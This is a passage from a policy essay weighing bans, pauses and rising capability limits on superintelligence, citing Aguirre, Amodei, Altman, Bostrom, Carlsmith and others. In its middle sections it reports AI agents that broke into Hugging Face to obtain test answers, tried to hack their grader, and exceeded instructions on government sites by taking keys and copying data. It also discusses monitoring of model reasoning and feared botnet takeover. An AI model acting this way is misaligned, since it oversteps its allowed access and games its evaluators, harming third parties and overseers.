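A superintelligence that cared about human welfare would not be under human control, because people sometimes give harmful orders and it would refuse them. People might not control an obedient system either. Aguirre compares the person in charge of one to a chief executive whose employees all work at 100 times the executive's speed. The executive could approve their proposals, and their advice would usually be good, but after a while the executive would only be clicking "yes". If one company or country did keep an obedient superintelligence under control, its rivals would see a threat to their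 existence and try to steal or destroy the system. Aguirre expects that to end in war, in several hostile parties having such systems, or in one group ruling the rest.

As *The Silent Consensus* suggests, AI short of superintelligence could sideline managers in the same way, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave part of Aguirre's problem unsolved. In 2024 he wanted to stop AI development near the level of that year's best systems, which developers have since far surpassed.

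Aguirre also expects specialised systems, directed by general models of moderate ability whose exchanges people can read, to supply most of what people want from AI, though more slowly. One such specialised system, AlphaFold, predicts the structure of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. *How to not build AGI*, from his later essay Keep the Future Human, proposes prohibiting runaway progress to superintelligence and managing the rest. Developers of a system that combines high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken care. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an expert system that only answers questions does not act by itself, so both would get lighter treatment.

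Aguirre considers what only superhuman AI might bring. Cures for most diseases and clean fusion power would be clear benefits. Nanotechnology and designer organisms would themselves be dangerous, and superhuman "advice" would in practice mean machines telling people what to do. He suspects that much of the race to build superhuman AI is about power. Societies have chosen not to pursue other technologies, such as human cloning, although no industry had a trillion dollars at stake in those cases.

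Aguirre's main argument for patience is that waiting is reversible and a fatal mistake is not. If humanity waits, it can still build superintelligence later, and "almost everyone" will share the benefits. That leaves out the people who die during the wait. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence quickly brought cures for most causes of death, a decade's delay would mean hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. Aguirre has to hold that the risk outweighs even this. His position is defensible if waiting greatly reduces the risk of extinction, but much less so if the reduction is small.

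### The October 2025 statement, and how long a ban should last

On 22 October 2025, Aguirre's institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Companies had ignored the institute's March 2023 request for a six-month halt to AI training (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). The new call drew an unusually mixed group of signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands of others later signed it.

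The institute also published a poll of Americans, reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the last figure to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because the other 95% also includes people who are unsure or who want modest rules.

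The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call for a superintelligence ban, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes a conditional ban, which ends when someone meets its conditions, rather than a permanent one like that in the Sanders-Casar bill. A permanent ban also has some public support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

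Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic, but they support a conditional prohibition. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they say it cannot, because researchers would eventually find cheaper methods or someone would get round the ban. They would use the time before then to make people cleverer through biotechnology, hoping that cleverer researchers could align a superintelligence at the first attempt. Aguirre wrote "Not now, perhaps not ever", and his later essay leaves a better-informed world to decide whether to build superintelligence.

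The difference between a permanent ban and a conditional one is smaller than it seems, because a future Congress can repeal a "permanent" law and a conditional ban might never end. If MIRI is right that only a real superintelligence can test whether alignment has worked, scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory alone. The October statement doesn't specify who would declare that consensus or which countries' public support would count.

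The officials who decide when to lift a conditional ban would be under great pressure to lift it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, where they reject a single international laboratory as a substitute for a ban. They doubt that officials could turn down promising research for decades. The operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test three times, and NASA had put off the Challenger launch three times, before each went ahead with fatal results.

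### What the experts' probabilities measure

Advocates of a prohibition often cite probabilities of disaster from people who work in the field. MIRI and its governance team rely on these:

| Who | When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at top AI conferences | 2023 | 38% of respondents | Share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at all tasks |
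| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | Chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | August 2023 | 10% to 90% | Chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, on what he would tell governments | By 2025 | 10% | Chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Dario Amodei | By 2025 | 10% to 25% | Chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
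| MIRI's research leadership | 2025 | More than 90% | Chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response soon |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because some concern extinction and others any catastrophe, and some assume that developers succeed in building superhuman AI. The 38% is the share of respondents who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, not the probability they assigned to it. Most respondents put the chance below 10%. None of the figures measures the chance that AI will dominate humans, which could happen without a catastrophe.

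These estimates are also judgements, not based on any record of similar events, and Hinton's two answers differ by a factor of five. A government cannot use them to determine whether the risk is 5% or 50%. But it is hard to call the danger negligible when the head of a leading AI company, who has a product to sell, puts it at 10% or more.

### Whether a ten per cent risk can justify a ban

*An International Agreement* argues that governments already impose strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a one-in-ten chance of disaster from superintelligence and would kill millions of times fewer people. It is replying to the objection that governments should not give up something so valuable to prevent a disaster that will probably not happen. Its example is nuclear power, where American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per reactor every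 10,000 years, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. By comparison, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths.

This reply works against someone who accepts a figure near 10%, but not against someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million. The comparison has a weakness here, because nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while AI researchers have only opinions. But a nuclear regulator would not accept ignorance of the risk as a reason to grant a licence. The operator has to show that the reactor is safe, and no AI developer can yet show this for a superintelligence.

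The comparison with nuclear reactors supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. Governments license reactors that meet the standard, and by the same logic they should license a superintelligence if one ever meets a comparable standard.

The reply also leaves out how much a ban would reduce the risk. MIRI's governance team admits that its proposed agreement would lose useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and open some routes to authoritarian rule. Even if the ban lowered the risk only from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, a large benefit to weigh against those drawbacks. But a ban that held back only careful developers could raise the risk, and a comparison with nuclear power cannot rule that out.

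## The case for limits that rise as safeguards improve

Altman and Brockman share Aguirre's worry that people could lose control of even a benevolent AI system, but they want developers to keep building. In their November 2026 essay for OpenAI, they propose industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and they say these limits should change over time. They would also require all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

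In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced, Altman argued for limiting intelligence because systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. He and Brockman think we could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, so solving alignment would not make limits unnecessary. Altman would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable. Aguirre's indefinite compute cap has no built-in way to rise, and the October 2025 statement sets only one limit. Altman and Brockman would set a series of limits so that developers could keep advancing while they gather evidence.

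For the first threshold they would look mainly at *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Brockman said in an interview covered in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Developers would then need another way to monitor their models before building more capable ones. Altman expects technical problems like this to determine the pace at first. After that, he thinks, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, which safety tests can't determine.

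Raising limits in steps carries its own risk because the examiners have to be right every time. Suppose, for illustration, that developers pass ten thresholds, and at each one there is a 2% chance that the examiners approve a system people cannot control. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At the lower thresholds people would probably survive a mistake and learn from it, which is the best reason for going in steps. Near the top they might not survive, and MIRI's objection that nobody gets a second attempt applies.

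### How much of the OpenAI proposal is missing

Altman and Brockman give no numerical limits or timetable, and they don't say who would enforce the rules. They suggest perplexity, combined with other tests, as the most promising measure. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He would be roughly right if each company judged its own safeguards, since it could then raise its limit whenever it liked. If an outside body judged the safeguards and could refuse to let a company raise its limit, the result would be a licensing system fairly close to what Sanders and Casar want after their pause.

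OpenAI was more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. OpenAI also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The 2026 essay includes neither proposal.

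A limit on AI's yearly rate of progress would give safety researchers a predictable amount of time for each step, but AI could still eventually get arbitrarily far ahead of people. A limit set relative to people could prevent that, but someone would have to measure the gap between machines and people. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to stay in control of AI, thinks staying in control requires some cap on the rate of progress. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak does not know a good way to set such a cap or make it work.

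Altman has at least put the burden of proof on developers. He told the United Nations Security Council in September that they should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control, as reported in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Applied strictly, this rule would be demanding, because it would apply before a company had a model to test, and would cover models the company never meant to release.

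### The employees' letter

Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Employees across the industry had described the same problem four months earlier in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that about 1,200 of them signed. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also described the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

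The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* credits this distinction with much of the letter's success, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether it was time to act.

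Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some had strong reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. The letter is therefore good evidence that people who build these systems worry about automated research, but rather weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

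OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. On the day it came out, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

### Amodei's case for buying time

By September, Amodei had decided the slowdown should begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

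The break-in began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. According to The Decoder, the models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Amodei was struck by how the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

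Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in interesting ways. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

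Whether he is right depends on how much researchers can learn about a superintelligence from weaker systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not hide their faults very well, so researchers can clearly learn something from present models. But experiments on them cannot rule out MIRI's fear of a later system that behaves well only while it is weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that time is valuable but thinks a year or two would be far too little. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China proved determined to race regardless, and then as slowly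 as he could without losing.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can build AI safely or how he would notice that he was wrong, and would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China and everyone else. Amodei's answer would show whether he and the supporters of a ban differ mostly about what is politically possible or about the risk itself.

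The September essay set out three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman endorsed it. Elon Musk did too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. As ChinaTalk points out, capabilities keep growing at the same speed inside a company that holds back releases, so doing this is not pacing.

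Coordination with China has advanced slightly. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The law that Amodei wants

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for legislation with five elements:

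1. *Risk assessments.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
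4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* When a company has a significantly more capable new model, it must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make later models more capable.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Companies may not go beyond certain capability thresholds until their safety and security have improved to match.

The pacing element closely resembles what Altman and Brockman propose, except that Amodei would write it into law.

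Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it actually uses. He also doubts that a legal duty to test models before release would change much unless a bad result has consequences, since the major laboratories already do such testing.

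The power to block a model would supply those consequences. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for using it, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland also supports the power, but thinks officials cannot avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment remains this poor. He sees the same problem with capability thresholds that rise as safety improves, and would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

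*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also create a blocking power, along with a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would override state AI laws, a step Amodei opposes. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the law.

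### How much a waiting period would slow things down

A wait of 90 days does not delay progress by 90 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model in the meantime. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, then

delay per new model = length of wait × (1 − 1/*k*)

This simple model assumes that the old one remains fully available, and that the wait for one model ends before the next one arrives.

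| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

So the rule slows research only slightly when AI contributes little to it, but slows it a lot when each model greatly speeds up development of the next. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement should work this way. If new models began to arrive every month, a 90-day wait would keep researchers about three models behind.

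Lifland's group used a much more detailed model of AI progress, and generously assumed that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland calls the wait a good first step and recommends a longer one. Amodei's proposal would allow that, since an agency could extend the wait substantially.

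Besides causing a delay, the limit would give safety researchers an advantage. Amodei would forbid only the use of the new model to increase capabilities, so for two or three months safety researchers could use the best model available while capability researchers could not. The value of this advantage depends on how well anyone can separate the two kinds of work. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, may serve both.

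### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far

OpenAI has stopped development of its models twice, first in July after the attack on Hugging Face and again in September. In between, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of models' reasoning. The company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's own safety rules. Brockman said OpenAI at one point put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold to work on security.

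The September pause came within hours of another disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. At the Department of Education they found developer keys for access to government data, and they copied information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another site. The agencies said that no confidential data had leaked. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI's *our principles* had already mentioned periods when developers and governments would need to solve serious safety problems before going further, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume.

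Anthropic's delay was more of a precaution. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which makes up for part of the lost time.

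In Lifland's model, the six-week delay has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is small because pretraining is only one part of the work, and research continues alongside it.

Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four. This is a good deal more than the pretraining delay achieves, though the 14-day wait has had less attention.

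*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether any of this happened. It points out that no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capability research during the 14 days. The delay was also already known by November, because Anthropic had told investors in October, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

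### Embedded evaluators

To address the problem of verification, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei says they can check at the level of "nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For example, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could see whether staff had used a new model for capability research on day ten.

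Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR such access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements covering METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz thinks that both companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised. He doesn't attribute this to bad faith, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

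Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about the present arrangement, in which METR can report that Anthropic broke a promise but can do nothing more. Under the law Amodei proposes, a regulator could act on such a report by blocking the model. Karpf's point is therefore a good argument for passing the law, and a reason not to expect too much of the evaluators before then.

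### Do the companies mean it?

Representative Casar responded to Amodei's November essay on the day it appeared, saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar called again for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei also wants a law, so they disagree over whether it should forbid superintelligence or manage progress toward it.

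Supporters of a ban have a stronger complaint about the companies' conduct. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more frontier models in early November. Karpf adds that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they intend to moderate the pace of this work, not stop it, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. OpenAI adds that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". The reply is consistent with what they promised, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the pace has been moderated.

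Amodei has an older defence of staying in the race, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which fits this account. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, towards better practices and towards superintelligence, and that this is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate.

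Other critics think Amodei is asking for too much regulation, and for selfish reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic supports regulation even when this gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. That does little to answer the charge, but the content of his proposal is better evidence against it. A company seeking rules that suit itself would want protection from state laws and lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. The waiting period would also most restrict whoever had the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. Sacks has a point about the other elements, though, because Anthropic already does much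 of what they require and its competitors would have to catch up.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer, and a subscriber whose chatbot improves more slowly gets less for the same money. But the subscribers will have to show that there was an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives do not amount to one.

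The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders coordination. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid much of the problem, since companies can obey the same statute without making agreements with one another.

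## The case against legal limits

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", thinks companies can slow down without a law. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces his September 2026 post, in which he told OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead and slow down, since they set the frontier they want to pace. He thought they had a commercial reason to do so, because a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack could face huge product-liability claims. He added that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence would be for them to agree not to build it. Five days later, chatbot subscribers sued several AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

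In a passage that appears in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, Amodei had already explained that he wanted a law because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Liability also has a gap, because a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over a disaster that would leave nobody to sue it.

Sacks accepts that slowing down might be sensible, but other opponents think that legal limits would do more harm than good, or that the danger is imaginary. Some of them expect AI to become extremely capable. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, but he told Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive." This is a good rule for harms that people can recover from, because legislators who wait know what they are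 legislating about, but it doesn't help if people can't recover from the first serious failure, as MIRI fears.

### Losing the race with China

The US government's main objection to limits is that they would give away the American lead. Its *AI Action Plan* describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards and gets the economic and security benefits. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The White House's fact sheet on his June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds that government should partner with innovators, "not stifle them".

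If the United States stopped developing AI and an authoritarian rival did not, the rival might gain a permanent military advantage. It might also be less careful about keeping its systems under control, so people who worry about machine dominance can take this argument against legal limits seriously too.

But Trump also said in September that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world." It is odd to be sure of that while believing AI is powerful enough to decide which country wins. The two beliefs are consistent only if such a system is much easier to control than to build, and that claim needs its own argument.

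Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives the race more careful treatment in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He is sympathetic to restraint and tries to weigh its costs honestly. He imagines two countries with these invented risks:

| What happens | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the world if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Your country builds superintelligence first | 50% | Your country |
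| The rival builds it first | 60% | The rival |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Some mixture of the two |

If the rival rushes, you have reason to rush too, since winning means a lower risk of extinction and a world you like better. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you may well prefer to hold back too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. The earlier payoff model has the same structure once the risk of catastrophe passes 7%.

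A government's choice also depends on how bad it thinks life under its rival would be. Suppose it values extinction at 0 and a world it leads at 100. Rushing alone, which carries an even chance of killing everyone, is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared world, so restraint is better if the government values that world at more than about 56. Suppose also that the shared world is worth halfway between a world the government leads and a world its rival leads. A government that values the rival's world at 20 values the shared world at 60, so it holds back. A government that thinks the rival's world is no better than extinction values the shared world at 50, which makes restraint worth 45, so it rushes.

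Carlsmith thinks that people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that permanent authoritarian rule is a real danger. He also warns that in a stag hunt, declaring that the other side will certainly cheat can lead it to cheat. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, but in public the US currently sounds more reluctant than China. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position. In November, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements", but that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because less capable systems will make the danger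 visible, though he expects a deal on recursive self-improvement to be harder (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises his reasons).

Carlsmith thinks inspection would be a hard problem even for two willing governments. If a treaty lets countries proceed once a system is safe, somebody has to examine the system. A domestic regulator can do this and keep the company's secrets, but an international body would employ people from rival countries, and the United States would assume that anything it showed them would reach Beijing. The leading country would therefore have to give up much of its technical lead to get permission to continue. A permanent ban avoids this problem because nobody applies for permission, but most advocates of restraint prefer conditional bans and rising limits, which would put the lead at risk.

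### Delaying the benefits

Aguirre's case for patience leaves out the people who will die while humanity waits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres its calculation on them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to establish superintelligence as a subject of study, takes its dangers seriously. But he thinks developing it is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, because everyone now alive is ageing, which is itself a fatal condition.

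Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. The average person has about 40 years left. If safe superintelligence extended that to 1,400 years, a 3% chance of it would give an expected 42 years, so launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy even with a 97% chance of catastrophe. The model leaves out a lot. For example, people may value their thousandth year less than their next one. Bostrom adds such considerations in later models and still finds that a high risk is often worth accepting.

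The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent". One can also object that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, whereas extinction would also prevent all future generations. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reply is that the calculation examines one part of a fuller moral view and isn't meant to settle policy by itself. A critic there still expects people to quote it as if it were meant to settle policy.

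Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but reaches a different conclusion about delay. If people are going to build superintelligence eventually, how fast the risk falls while they wait matters more than how high it is now. Let *p* be the present risk of catastrophe from superintelligence, *d* the amount by which another year of safety work would lower it, and *r* the yearly risk from everything else. If safe superintelligence would remove that other risk entirely, waiting one more year pays when

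(1 − *r*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

which is roughly *d* > *r*(1 − *p*). For a present risk of 10%, the required fall is as follows.

| Risk that people run while waiting | *r* per year | Fall in AI risk that makes a year's wait worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's death, Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | 0.68 percentage points |
| An individual's death, Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | 2.3 percentage points |
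| Another catastrophe that ends civilisation, Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points |

Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily lower the risk enough to justify the delay, especially if future generations count. He is much less confident that decades of delay would. Bostrom would also accept some delay, but at most a few years, and only once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

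Bostrom may be wrong to leave the delay until so late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress and finds that, in its basic version, a one-month pause helps most at the start, when it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. That raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12% in relative terms. If developers also move their research computers to safety work during the pause, the hazard falls by 0.255. A pause that starts after about month 16 does harm, because the models already in use are dangerous by then and little later risk remains to prevent. The result can reverse if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects, but nobody yet knows how large that effect will be.

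The lost benefits of AI are a strong argument against a permanent ban, or against waiting for a formal proof of safety that may never come, but a weak argument against a delay of a few years during which researchers make real progress.

### Concentrating power

A government that decides who may build powerful AI could reward its friends, punish its critics and keep the best systems for itself. Carlsmith worries about this more than about any other harm from restraint, but mainly at the international level. Within the United States, he points out, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. No such neutral body exists between great powers. An international limit might therefore push countries towards a single shared AI project, or towards letting one country enforce the limit with overwhelming, AI-powered military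 force. In either case, a very small number of people, rather than machines, might dominate everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this fear is exaggerated. They argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that states already regulate an enormous number of things and that forbidding one more technology would hardly be noticeable. Treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. This is a good defence of a ban, under which no one gets superintelligence. It is less persuasive for a licensing system like the one Sanders and Casar propose for advanced AI after their pause, because the official who grants the licences decides who gets the power.

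Leaving the law as it is doesn't spread power widely either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the present arrangement as a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. The government also intervenes more than it claims. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration's actions since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 amount to a de facto licensing system, which contradicts the June order.

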